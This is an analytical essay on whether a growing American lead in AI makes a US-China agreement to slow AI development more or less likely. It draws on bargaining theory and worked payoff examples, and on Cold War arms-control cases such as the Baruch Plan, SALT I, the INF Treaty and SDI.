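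Amodei wants a slowdown that preserves democracies' lead. According to TechRadar, he wrote that pacing AI development requires keeping their advantage over autocracies "as large as possible", and he would keep the export controls on chips while talking to China. Washington may find this version easiest to accept, but it gives Beijing little reason to sign. The Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper quoted by Alberto, called Amodei's plan an attempt to uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" and exclude China from governing AI.

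Aarne and Petrie reply that the terms do not have to be equal. If the leader does not want to join, the laggard can offer concessions until the leader prefers the deal to racing.

If winning is worth 2, losing is worth nothing and the risk of catastrophe is 20%, as before, but America would win 80% of races, then racing is worth 1.28 to America and 0.32 to China. An equal deal worth 1 to each would be much better than racing for China, but America would refuse it. However, the deal is worth 2 to the two countries combined, while the race is worth only 1.6. If they can divide that 2 as they like, any split that gives America between 1.28 and 1.68 leaves both better off than racing.

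That room for agreement exists only because racing risks catastrophe. Without that risk, racing would be worth 1.6 to America and 0.4 to China, the same total of 2 as the deal, so neither could gain without the other losing. Both governments also have to believe in the danger. If America thinks the risk is zero while China thinks it is 20%, America will demand at least 1.6 and China will concede at most 1.68, which leaves very little room to bargain. Persuading the more sceptical government of the danger may therefore help a deal as much as well-designed terms.

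Aarne and Petrie suggest that a leader with an 80% chance of winning might join even an equal agreement, but the choice is close on the values they consider reasonable. If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk is 10%, the leader would expect 1.08 from racing and stay out. At a 20% risk, it would expect 0.96 and join.

It is less clear what the two countries would divide. They could split computing power, access to the best models and control over the rules, but not a decisive advantage. Aarne and Petrie discuss one arrangement in which AI chips would stop working normally unless every major power regularly approved their software. China would then have a veto over further development even if its own models were worse. However, a government that had secretly unlocked its own chips could abuse its veto by refusing to renew approval for everyone else's.

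Friedman's harder objection is that verification cannot give either state a reason to keep accepting the deal as technology, leaders and relative power change. Suppose the first agreement gives America 1.5 and China 0.5. If China learns to make much better chips, and its chance of winning a race rises from 20% to 40%, racing becomes worth 0.64 to it, more than the 0.5 it gets from the deal. China would do better to leave, even if nobody had cheated and every inspection had gone well. If America expects this, it has a reason to demand more at the start or refuse to sign.

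The two countries could renegotiate as power shifted, and the treaty Scher and colleagues propose would let them change its thresholds after it took effect. In the example, America could raise China's share to 0.7 and keep 1.3 for itself, which is still better than the 0.96 it could now expect from a race. But that would require an American president to give up part of an advantage that an earlier one had secured, just as China was getting stronger. An agreement that limited chip production as well as training would slow the shift in power and delay that concession, though China would have to accept limits on the chip industry it is building to escape American controls.

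## Whether strength makes a rival more willing to agree

Supporters of a larger American lead often argue that it would also make China more willing to agree to a slowdown. "Strength" can mean at least four things in this argument:

- A capability lead: America's best models are well ahead of China's.
- Denial: America withholds chips or other inputs that China needs to catch up.
- A threat: America promises to do some harm, such as imposing sanctions or sabotaging data centres, if China refuses a deal.
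- A credible ability to race: America could speed up quickly if talks failed or China cheated.

Denying China chips gives America something to trade, because it can start selling them. A lead is harder to trade, since America could give it up only by sharing its models or waiting for China to catch up. America loses little by making threats if China gives in, but if China doesn't, America has to carry them out or lose credibility. The ability to race is probably the easiest to combine with a deal. America could keep chips, power plants and researchers ready without widening its lead or denying China anything, and China would then gain less by stalling or cheating.

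### Better terms or a better chance of a deal

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why governments fight when war destroys things they could have shared. Let *p* be country A's chance of winning, and let *a* and *b* be the damage war would do to A and B, as fractions of the prize's value. A will accept any share of the prize above *p* − *a*, and B will concede any share up to *p* + *b*. Both countries therefore always prefer a range of deals to fighting, and the width of that range is *a* + *b* whatever *p* is.

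A race that risks catastrophe has the same structure. In the earlier bargaining example, where America would win 80% of races, both countries gain from any deal that gives America between 1.28 and 1.68 out of a total of 2. If America would win only half, the range is 0.8 to 1.2, which is also 0.4 wide. A bigger lead gets America better terms, but it doesn't by itself create more room for a deal.

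A lead can even prevent a deal if the countries can't divide the benefits in whatever proportions they like. America would accept an equal split if it thought it had a 50% chance of winning the race, but not if it thought its chance was 80%.

Fearon gives two main reasons why governments miss deals that would benefit both sides. They have private information about their strength and resolve and reasons to lie about it, and they can't always commit to keeping their promises. Strength may help with the information problem, but growing strength makes the commitment problem worse.

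### The case for strength

In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic claims that the prospects for productive engagement with China are "best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". It also expects a lead to give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade, partly by attracting allies to American AI. Anthropic offers no historical case, data or study to support either claim. The engagement it describes is mostly dialogue with Chinese experts about AI safety, which is much easier to arrange than a slowdown.

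A better argument for strength is that it could correct the weaker side's overestimate of its chances. Suppose America correctly thinks it would win 80% of races, while China thinks it would win half. America then demands at least 1.28 from a deal and China at least 0.8. These demands add up to 2.08, which is more than the deal is worth, so they can't agree. If the American lead became too obvious to dispute, China would lower its estimate to 20% and accept anything above 0.32. This fits McGuire's observation that China is close enough to think it can catch up.

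The stronger side may also have more to offer. In a 2024 essay, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain military superiority ("the stick") while offering to share AI's benefits with countries that supported the coalition ("the carrot"). Under this plan, the coalition's adversaries would eventually do better to accept the benefits and "give up competing with democracies". The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* quotes this passage and predicts that people who hold this view will have "a rude awakening" about how superpowers behave. Even if the strategy worked, it would get China to stop competing without getting the United States to slow down as well.

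Finally, a strong country can make the first concession at less risk. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that a state which could survive being cheated doesn't have to assume the worst, because it can wait to see what its rival does. If America paused for one month and China carried on, America would lose at most an eighth of an eight-month lead, but it could lose all of a one-month lead. Jervis also recommends splitting a large deal into small steps, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats on one. America could offer a one-month pause and extend it only if China reciprocated.

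This argument supports having a lead, but not waiting for a larger one. IFP wants America to extend its lead for "time and leverage", but it also wants the government to use its existing dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify an agreement. That is more sensible than postponing talks until America feels strong enough.

### Why a growing lead can prevent a deal

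A country whose power is growing can't credibly promise not to use that power later. Fearon calls this a commitment problem and argues that it can lead a declining state to attack while it still has a reasonable chance of winning. The declining state may fear only the terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not an attack.

Suppose China has a 40% chance of winning a race that starts now, so racing is worth 0.64 to it. America offers a slowdown but keeps its chip controls, which would reduce China's chance of winning to 20% after a year. America could then demand new terms, and China would have to accept little more than racing would be worth to it at that point.

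If a tenth of the deal's value comes in the first year, America can give China at most that whole tenth, or 0.2, in that year. The remaining years would be worth about 0.29 to China, which is nine-tenths of the 0.32 it could then expect from a race. The total is 0.49, which is less than China can expect from racing now. Both countries would prefer a deal that America was sure to keep, but America has no way to guarantee that it would keep one.

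If China's chance were already 20% and likely to stay there, racing would be worth only 0.32 to China, which would accept any reliable offer above that. The obstacle to an agreement is therefore the expected growth of the lead rather than its size. Anthropic hopes the lead will still be growing in 2028, which would keep that obstacle in place.

More trust in American intentions wouldn't solve the problem. Fearon shows that it can arise even if each government understands the other's motives perfectly, because the temptation to reopen the deal comes from the change in power. In practice, China would probably also be unsure about American motives. *The Purposes of Arms Control* distinguishes three aims of arms control (disarmament, stability and advantage) and finds that policymakers have often pursued several at once. If America proposed a slowdown while keeping its chip controls, Beijing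 could reasonably suspect that it was at least partly seeking advantage.

If China expected to fall further behind, it might use force as well as refuse a deal. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's explanations to superintelligence and concludes that they create a significant risk of pre-emptive war, with the commitment problem contributing more. The Cairo Review warns that Beijing might move against Taiwan if it thought American companies were close to AGI with chips made there. But it also says officials in Beijing probably haven't worked out what a decisive advantage would mean, in which case they might not see the danger in time to act on it.

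America could reduce the problem by limiting its own growth. Fearon notes that in classical balance-of-power politics, states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make gains too, which gave the rivals less reason to attack. An AI agreement could similarly fix the ratio of the two countries' computing power, or let China buy more chips as America added its own.

However, chips are a source of power, so selling them to China would strengthen it in the next round of bargaining. Finland faced the same problem in 1939, when the Soviet Union demanded some small islands for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused largely because they expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more, and their refusal led to a war that Fearon says both sides wanted to avoid.

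Fearon adds that concessions of this kind should lead to war only if even the smallest possible one would change the balance of power sharply. Chips are a safer concession than a frontier model's weights because America can sell chips in small batches and stop if China cheats, but it can't usefully hand over part of the weights. Powell (2006) argues that the commitment problems Fearon describes share a basic mechanism. If so, a deal that kept the balance of power steady might ease several of them at once.

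### Why the stronger side may lose interest

Even if American strength makes China more willing to agree, it may make America less willing. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Japan repeatedly offered Russia compromises over Korea and Manchuria. The Russian government didn't want a war in Asia, but it thought Japan was too weak to dare attack, so it made no real concessions. Japan's chief of staff thought his country had about an even chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan attacked and won the war.

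Japan couldn't easily have corrected Russia's mistake. Russia had no reason to believe claims about the quality of Japan's army, and explaining the war plan would have made it less likely to work. A Chinese laboratory with a secret algorithm might face the same difficulty, because proving that it had caught up could mean revealing the algorithm. America could then overestimate its lead and demand too much.

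A lead could also reduce America's interest in a deal by making a race safer. If it lowered the risk of catastrophe in a race from 20% to 16%, the race's combined value to the two countries would rise from 1.6 to 1.68. The gain from a deal would then shrink by a fifth, from 0.4 to 0.32.

Jervis thinks cooperation is most likely when a state would lose little if its rival cheated but a lot if cooperation broke down. A state with a large lead would lose little from cheating, but it also tends to have less to lose from a breakdown because it expects to do well in a race. He worries that such a state leaves others "few hostages for its good behavior", so they have little leverage over it. Fear of losing control of its own AI is the main thing that could keep a strong America interested in a deal.

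### When a build-up signals resolve

America may want to convince China that it will race if talks fail. Saying so is not enough, because America would say the same thing if it were bluffing. Fearon argues that a signal is informative only if it involves a loss or risk that a less determined state would be unwilling to accept.

By that standard, the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies spend on data centres are a weak signal of the government's resolve, because the companies expect to earn the money back and would spend most of it anyway. The spending does show that America can race. Chip controls are a better signal of resolve, since American companies lose sales because of them, but they also harm China directly and so look more hostile.

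Building up strength can also change what a state wants. Slantchev (2004) points out that mobilising an army costs the state money whether or not war comes, and improves its chance of winning if it does. Similarly, a government that subsidised a huge computing cluster to get a better deal would find racing more attractive once the cluster was finished, and might then ask for more.

Kydd (2000), in *Arms Races and Arms Control*, models the hawkish view that an arms race can be useful. In his model, two states have a conflict of interest, and at least one may be unable to bear the strain of higher military spending. Racing can reveal whether that state can bear it, which may make war less likely by reducing uncertainty.

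The earlier example of false hopes might also apply to AI. Suppose China thinks there is an even chance that American investors will soon lose patience. It puts its chance of winning the race at 80% if they do and 20% if they don't, or 50% overall. If American spending holds up for another year, China lowers its estimate to 20% and a deal becomes possible. A deal also becomes possible if the spending collapses, but on China's terms.

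This is the best theoretical case for a build-up, but it applies less well to AI than to weapons. Stockpiling missiles doesn't usually set them off, whereas a year of racing to build more capable AI could itself cause a loss of control or give one side a decisive advantage. Kydd also finds support for hawks' more pessimistic claim that arms control is hardest to achieve when it is most needed.

Jervis worries more about what a build-up suggests about a state's intentions. The security dilemma is worst when rivals can't distinguish weapons for attack from weapons for defence. If they can, a state that wants only to protect itself can show this by what it buys. Much of AI is hard to classify this way. A model that finds software flaws, for example, can help fix them or exploit them. Protecting model weights, repairing software and preparing for epidemics are more clearly defensive.

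Rivals also judge a state's intentions by whether it wants more than it needs. At a naval conference in 1930, Japan asked for 70% as many heavy cruisers as America, but the Americans insisted on 60%. A Japanese spokesman said the extra margin would let America attack, so the Japanese public would conclude that America wanted to keep that option. American naval officers agreed that a 60% ratio would endanger Japan's control of its home waters. By the same reasoning, China should be less alarmed if America seeks a fixed lead for a stated safety purpose than if it seeks a lead "as large as possible", which is Amodei's goal.

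A build-up is therefore most likely to signal resolve when China trusts America's intentions but doubts its staying power, and when America says in advance what would make it stop building. If China already suspects that America wants to dominate it, the same build-up will probably confirm the suspicion. But reassurance can also be dangerous. Jervis notes that in the 1930s Britain tried to satisfy what it saw as Germany's limited and legitimate grievances, and so helped an aggressor.

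Jervis argues that coercion is likely to fail unless a state can make conflict the worst outcome for its rival. An American threat to race doesn't do this in the prisoner's dilemma, because China gets a payoff of 2 if both countries race and only 1 if it alone holds back.

If a larger American lead reduced China's payoff in a race from 2 to 0.5, the threat of a race would make China stop. But America would then get 4 by continuing alone and only 3 from a joint slowdown, so it would have no reason to slow down itself.

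### How the risks add up

Strength could make a race less dangerous but also make a deal less likely. To see which effect matters more, suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5% with a deal and 20% in a race (both numbers are invented). The total risk is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each outcome is.

| | Chance of a deal | Risk in a race | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal unlikely, no extra strength | 20% | 20% | 17% |
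| Deal unlikely, extra strength | 5% | 16% | 15.45% |
| Deal plausible, no extra strength | 40% | 20% | 14% |
| Deal plausible, extra strength | 10% | 16% | 14.9% |

Strength helps when a deal was unlikely anyway, and does harm when it ruins a good chance of one. If strength lowers the risk from a race to 16%, it is worthwhile even if it eliminates any chance of a deal, as long as that chance was below about 27% to begin with. If the chance was 40%, the same reduction in risk is worthwhile only if the chance stays above about 18%.

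Much of the disagreement about strength may therefore come from different estimates of how likely a deal was to begin with. People who think China would never keep an agreement see little to lose by antagonising it. If strength instead raised the chance of a deal from 20% to 30%, as its supporters hope, total risk would fall to 12.7%.

The calculation also depends on how much safer strength makes a race. If strength lowers the risk only from 20% to 19%, because companies don't use their lead for safety, it does more harm than good if it also cuts the chance of a deal from 20% to below about 14%.

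### What would tell the two theories apart

Theories differ on whether strength makes a rival more or less willing to negotiate, and they lead to different predictions about both the US and China.

| What to watch | If strength helps | If strength hurts |
|---|---|---|
| China, after America's lead grows or controls tighten | offers to limit its own frontier AI | suspends talks, hides more work or spends more on chips |
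| China, after controls loosen | loses interest in limits | becomes more willing to discuss them |
| America, as its lead grows | still offers to limit its own AI | demands more or postpones talks |
| China, if America offers to cap its own computing power | changes its position little | becomes more willing to agree |

China's response to a believable cap on the American lead would be especially useful to observe because it directly tests the commitment problem. If China had refused a deal mainly because it feared that lead would grow, the cap should make it more willing to agree, but if it had refused because it still expected to win, it might treat the cap as an opportunity to catch up.

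Talks alone are weak evidence that China wants a slowdown, because China might attend them to get chip controls lifted. That would show only that the controls give America something to trade. An offer by China to limit its own models would be much better evidence.

It would also help to find times when only one kind of strength changed. If a new American model widened the lead while chip controls stayed the same, China's response would be better evidence about the effect of leads than of denial. The reverse would be true if Washington loosened controls while the lead stayed the same.

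## What the Cold War record shows

The United States negotiated with the Soviet Union over nuclear weapons for more than 40 years, sometimes when it was far ahead and sometimes when the two were roughly equal. Some people cite this record as evidence that strength makes a rival more willing to negotiate, and others cite it as evidence of the opposite. Four negotiations matter most to this dispute.

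| Negotiation | Balance of power | American pressure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | US monopoly on the atomic bomb | the monopoly, and continued production of bombs | no agreement |
| ABM Treaty and SALT I, 1969–1972 | near-parity, with a US lead in warheads | a planned missile defence system | tight limits on missile defence, none on multiple warheads |
| INF Treaty, 1979–1987 | parity overall, with a Soviet lead in medium-range missiles | new US missiles in Europe | both sides destroyed all missiles of this kind |
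| Strategic Defense Initiative and START, 1983–1991 | parity overall, with a US lead in technology | research on a shield against missiles | deep cuts, after a long deadlock over the shield |

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would take over the most dangerous atomic work everywhere, and the United States would then give up its bombs. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which no country could veto. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed disarming first. Countries would destroy all atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, and the veto would stay. The Commission backed the American plan in December by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan failed because Moscow could veto it in the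 Security Council.

Much of the quarrel was about who would go first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would begin by opening its atomic resources to a survey, while America went on making bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because America could have learned what it wanted to know and then withdrawn. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, made the same objection at the time, comparing the plan to a card game in which the Soviet Union had to show its only two cards before America decided whether to keep playing.

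America's nuclear monopoly did not frighten Stalin into a deal. In August 1945, the month America bombed Hiroshima, he started a crash programme to build his own bomb. US Secretary of State James Byrnes first took a hard line, then tried cooperation late that year after finding that the bomb did not help him in talks with the Soviets. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Soviet negotiators argued that talks could not be fair while America could use its monopoly to coerce others.

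The monopoly also made American officials less interested in a deal. Many expected it to last for many years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry, skills and high-grade uranium to catch up soon, but it tested its first bomb in August 1949. The officials' weaker interest in a deal fits Jervis's worry that a state with a large lead sees little to lose if cooperation fails.

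It's harder to show that the monopoly caused the failure, because Stalin might have refused a deal with an equal too. Andrei Gromyko, who had presented the Soviet plan, said 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb. Soviet cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that in November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for international inspections, but he may only have wanted to make the Soviet position look reasonable. Some historians think Baruch's plan was propaganda too.

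Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were more than enough reasons for the plan to fail. They think only very different circumstances, such as equal military power or Stalin dying in 1945, could have saved it. The case shows that even an overwhelming lead may not get a rival to agree, but it provides little evidence about whether a smaller lead would have worked better.

### Missile defence and SALT I

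America offered the Soviet Union a freeze on nuclear forces in 1964, when America was well ahead, and the Soviets refused. President Johnson tried again in 1967, at a meeting with Premier Alexei Kosygin in Glassboro, New Jersey, but Kosygin changed the subject whenever Johnson raised it. America then had 1,054 launchers for long-range land-based missiles, and expected the Soviet Union to have at most about 550 by the middle of 1968. Kieninger writes in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (2016) that Soviet leaders wanted to negotiate only after they reached parity. In June 1968, with their build-up well under way, they said they were ready to talk.

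The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) until November 1969. By the time the United States and the Soviet Union signed agreements in May 1972, the Soviet build-up had turned American superiority into parity, according to an official history by the U.S. Department of Defense.

This sequence is better evidence than the Baruch Plan, because the Soviet Union turned down a freeze while it was behind and negotiated as it caught up. It still doesn't isolate the effect of parity, because the Soviet leadership had changed in 1964 and both countries had begun to worry about the cost of building missile defences.

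President Nixon's Safeguard system was meant to shoot down incoming missiles, but Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger also saw it as a bargaining chip that could win Soviet concessions on offensive missiles (Burr 2001, *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*). Safeguard survived in the Senate in August 1969 only because the vice president broke a tie.

The bargaining chip seems to have partly worked. The Soviet Union wanted a separate agreement on missile defences, but Kissinger refused because he would have had nothing left to trade for limits on Soviet missiles. In 1971 Moscow accepted that the deal would include some limits on offensive weapons. The resulting Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two defended sites. An interim agreement, SALT I, froze the number of missile launchers for five years.

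But America probably could not have built all of what it was trading away. Congress disliked the cost and doubted the technology. In April 1970 the White House proposed that each country defend only its capital. Burr suggests that Nixon and Kissinger may have expected Moscow to refuse, which would have helped them get more money from Congress. The Soviets quickly accepted, and the White House then looked for ways to keep its other sites. So the Soviet Union's interest in a treaty did not depend on Safeguard alone.

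America was far less willing to trade its real advantage. It had begun testing MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which let one missile send several nuclear warheads to different targets. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, wanted both countries to stop where they were, with no MIRVs and no missile defences, but Nixon forbade him to propose it.

Smith had good reason to hurry. Each country could check a ban on testing from a distance, because satellites and radar could detect test flights. But once a country had finished its tests, nobody could tell from outside whether a missile in its silo carried one warhead or several. America finished its main tests in the summer of 1970.

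Congress wanted a ban on MIRVs, so in April 1970 the White House proposed one that it expected Moscow to reject. The proposal required inspections on Soviet territory and banned testing and deploying MIRVs, but not producing them. The United States was further along in its tests, so it could have stockpiled MIRVs under these terms. The Soviets instead proposed a ban on production and deployment that left them free to test. Kieninger concedes that nobody knows whether they would have accepted Smith's simpler freeze.

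The 1972 agreement therefore limited launchers but not warheads. It allowed the Soviet Union about 2,350 launchers and America 1,710, but the American missiles could carry about 5,900 warheads, compared with 3,700 for the Soviet missiles.

That advantage was brief. The Soviet Union tested MIRVs in 1973, began deploying them in 1974 and then added about 500 warheads a year. Because Soviet missiles were larger, MIRVs eventually threatened America's own silos. Kissinger tried to persuade the Soviets to keep MIRVs off their land-based missiles while America kept its own, a position he privately called "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". Brezhnev refused. In late 1974 the two countries agreed in outline on equal limits. By then America had little left to offer in exchange for a ban.

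Historians disagree about whether this was a blunder. Kieninger calls it a self-defeating mistake. *Salt I*, an evaluation written several years after the agreements, calls the failure to ban MIRVs their main shortcoming but judges the agreements a substantial achievement overall. The historian John Maurer argues that American leaders used the talks to steer the competition towards areas where they were ahead, so on his account the gap was largely deliberate. These views are compatible, since America could have sought an advantage and misjudged how long it would last.

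### Missiles in Europe

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of western Europe. In December 1979 NATO made a "dual-track" decision. It would deploy 572 American medium-range missiles in Europe from 1983, and in the meantime America would negotiate limits on such missiles on both sides.

In 1981 President Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped all its missiles of this kind. Moscow refused to give up missiles it already had in return for America not deploying new ones. When the first American missiles arrived in November 1983, the Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks.

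Four years later the two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, according to Brookings (2016). The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 of these and America 846.

Supporters of pressure can point out that the 1987 treaty went further than Reagan's 1981 offer. The main difference in 1987 was that America had missiles in place to trade. The Soviets had walked out of talks over those missiles, but they also agreed to resume talks in January 1985, while the missiles were still there. Mikhail Gorbachev's leadership can't explain their return, because he came to power two months later.

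Gorbachev helps explain why the two sides agreed. For more than a year after the walkout, pressure alone had produced no treaty. Under Gorbachev, the Soviet Union stopped insisting on compensation for British and French missiles and accepted inspectors on its territory. In February 1987 he also dropped his demand that a deal on intermediate-range missiles wait for one on missile defence. In 1988 he announced a cut of 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return, which suggests he wanted a smaller military for his own reasons.

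Reagan had changed too. In a January 1984 speech he stressed the two countries' common interest in avoiding war. His secretary of state, George Shultz, favoured solving small problems to make big ones easier, as Kieninger describes in a separate study. Leffler, in *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (2018), argues that Reagan's sincerity and desire to negotiate reassured Gorbachev. Many of Reagan's advisers distrusted Gorbachev and disliked Reagan's wish to abolish nuclear weapons.

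The deployment probably made this particular treaty possible, since Reagan's 1981 offer had failed partly because he had nothing to trade. It was not enough by itself, and a Soviet leader with other priorities might have responded with more missiles. The deployment also carried risks. In November 1983, some Soviet officials may have feared that NATO's Able Archer exercise was cover for a nuclear attack, though historians dispute how serious the scare was.

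The most useful detail for a slowdown in AI may be that America gave up all the new missiles it had deployed. NATO had said from the start that it would accept limits on them in return for limits on Soviet missiles. Anthropic and Amodei, by contrast, want the American lead in AI to last, so on their terms that lead would be a poor bargaining chip.

### Reagan's missile shield

In March 1983 Reagan announced research on a shield that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars", included plans for weapons in space. Soviet leaders feared that it would protect America from retaliation, or at least start an expensive new race.

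People who favor negotiating from strength cite the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) most often, and it probably helped bring the Soviet Union back to negotiations. The talks that the two sides agreed to in January 1985 covered space weapons as well as nuclear ones, largely because Moscow wanted to stop SDI. Fear of SDI may also have encouraged Gorbachev to offer deep cuts in long-range missiles.

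At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed in outline to limit each side to 6,000 long-range nuclear warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers. They even discussed abolishing nuclear weapons. But Gorbachev wanted SDI research confined to laboratories for ten years in return. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement.

Reagan offered to share the missile shield once it worked. Gorbachev replied that he could not take this seriously, since America would not even share oil equipment or dairy machinery. China, which can't freely buy American chips, could give the same reply to Amodei's proposed offer to share AI's benefits.

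The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in July 1991, used the limits of 6,000 warheads and 1,600 delivery vehicles that the two leaders had discussed at Reykjavik. In 1989 the Soviet Union had stopped insisting on an agreement about SDI. By then Congress had cut the programme's budget, and Soviet scientists were arguing that their country could overwhelm or evade a missile shield for much less than the shield would cost to build.

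SDI seems to have helped start the bargaining and then helped delay its result. America got its cuts in the end without giving up the research, which supports the view that SDI was leverage. But the limits had been available since 1986, and the treaty came after the Soviets had become less afraid of SDI, which suggests it was also an obstacle. Disputes over cruise missiles and how to verify limits on mobile launchers also contributed to the delay.

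The New Republic's *The Myth of Reagan's Cold War Toughness Haunts American Foreign Policy* challenges the wider claim that tough policies ended the Cold War. No one can test what SDI would have achieved without Gorbachev. But if the threat of SDI had been decisive, it should have produced a treaty at Reykjavik, when Soviet anxiety about the shield was near its height.

SDI also put an earlier bargain, the ABM Treaty, at risk. Government lawyers reinterpreted the treaty so that America could develop and test defences in space, Burr reports. A later administration restored the stricter reading, but America left the treaty in 2002, when Russia was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been. This is close to Fearon's commitment problem, but the problem took 30 years to appear, and the treaty limited missile defences for most of that time.

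### What larger samples show

Four cases are too few to isolate the effect of strength from everything else that changed, so political scientists have also compared larger numbers of disputes. Their results conflict, partly because the studies measure different things.

In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), Matthew Kroenig studied 20 crises between nuclear states from 1945 to 2001. He found that states with more nuclear weapons than their opponents were more likely to achieve their basic goals. He thinks these states can take greater risks because they would suffer somewhat less in a nuclear war.

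In the same issue, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann's *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013) examined more than 200 threats between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour or face military force. Threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than those from other states. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are of little use for seizing territory, and that using them to punish a refusal would harm the attacker so much that few targets believe the threat.

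Kroenig's 52 observations provide less evidence than 52 separate disputes would, because he counted each pair of states from both sides and took several pairs from some crises. Counting both sides adds little new evidence if one side's victory is the other's defeat. Sechser and Fuhrmann studied many more separate disputes, but most of the threats came from states without nuclear weapons, whose disputes may have differed in other ways.

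Both findings could be true. A state can succeed in Kroenig's data by holding on to what it has, while Sechser and Fuhrmann count only attempts to make another state do something. Asking China to slow its AI development is such an attempt, so their result is more relevant. Neither study measures whether a stronger state is more likely to get an arms agreement, which both countries have to keep for years after a crisis has passed.

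Both samples also depend on which disputes become public. A weak state may give in quietly before a crisis starts, or challenge a strong one only when it cares strongly about the issue. The crises scholars can count may therefore understate the effect of strength. Sechser and Fuhrmann try to correct for this statistically, but records of quiet concessions are often missing.

*Arms Races and Cooperation* (1985), by George Downs, David Rocke and Randolph Siverson, uses historical arms races to compare three ways of ending one: acting alone, bargaining tacitly by matching the rival's moves, and negotiating formally. Which one works depends largely on what the rivals want. If both prefer racing to mutual restraint, neither matching moves nor talking will produce cooperation until their preferences change. Even if both want restraint, matching moves can fail when they have poor information about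 each other's forces, because a country may punish a violation that never happened. These findings offer little support for any general rule about strength.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Coe and Vaynman examine why rivals seldom limit their weapons. They tested their theory of inspections on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers during the Cold War. They conclude that the main obstacle was the difficulty of proving compliance without exposing oneself to attack. The competitions they studied account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, but they include few rivalries, and the paper does not test whether pressure makes a deal more likely.

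The MIRV episode fits this account well. In 1969 America and the Soviet Union could have checked a ban on flight tests without sending inspectors into each other's missile bases. A few years later, checking a full ban would have been far more intrusive. If the same is true of AI, when two countries negotiate may matter as much as how far ahead one of them is.

### What the cases share

The clearest pattern is that the Soviet Union would not agree to stay behind the United States. It rejected the Baruch Plan and the freeze proposed in 1964 when it was far weaker, and made its main agreements on nuclear forces when it was close to parity. This counts against the idea that a larger American lead would make China more willing to accept a slowdown that preserves that lead.

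But unequal power did not prevent every agreement. In 1963, when America was well ahead in nuclear weapons, it and the Soviet Union agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground testing remained legal, so the Soviet Union could keep trying to catch up. In 2002 a much weaker Russia signed a treaty on deep cuts in warheads. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* argues that such agreements were relatively easy because the superpower rivalry had faded. So the terms of a deal and the hostility between the parties seem to matter as well as the balance of power.

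America was reluctant to limit the technologies in which it led. It wanted to hold on to its bombs until the last stage of the Baruch Plan, to keep its MIRVs under SALT I, and to preserve its planned missile shield at the Reykjavik summit. The INF Treaty is the main exception, though America was not ahead in the class of missile the treaty banned. This fits the earlier point that strength can make the stronger side less willing to agree.

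Pressure helped most when it gave the United States something it was prepared to trade, as with the Safeguard missile defense system and US missiles in Europe. This supports using chip controls as leverage in negotiations, as long as Washington is willing to relax them.

These patterns could easily be coincidences. If the balance of power had no effect and one of the four negotiations was bound to fail, there would still be a one in four chance that it would be the one held during the American monopoly. The cases are also not independent, because they involve the same two countries, and Gorbachev led the Soviet Union at the end of two of them.

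Choosing famous negotiations as evidence also introduces bias. People remember the INF Treaty as a success for pressure because the negotiations produced a treaty. They seldom study the many months when pressure produced only more weapons, or the weapons a government never built because it had decided not to compete. A fair test would compare periods of high and low pressure, whether or not anyone was negotiating, but the Cold War has too few comparable periods to do this well.

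### Missiles and models

The nuclear record may also be a poor guide to bargaining over AI. Once a country can retaliate after any attack, more warheads add little to its security, so the Soviet Union could eventually stop building them without becoming much less secure. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which the strategic value of AI would level off in this way. Two countries with equally good models might still fear that the next improvement would be decisive, so parity might do less to make an agreement possible.

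During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could use satellites to count each other's missile silos, and inspectors could watch a missile being cut up. AI models are harder to verify, because a country can delete a model in front of inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere. Negotiators can count chips, but SALT I shows the danger of limiting only what is easy to count. After it froze the number of missile launchers, both superpowers put more warheads on each one. The United States and China might respond to a freeze on chips by putting more effort into algorithms that get greater ability from the same hardware.

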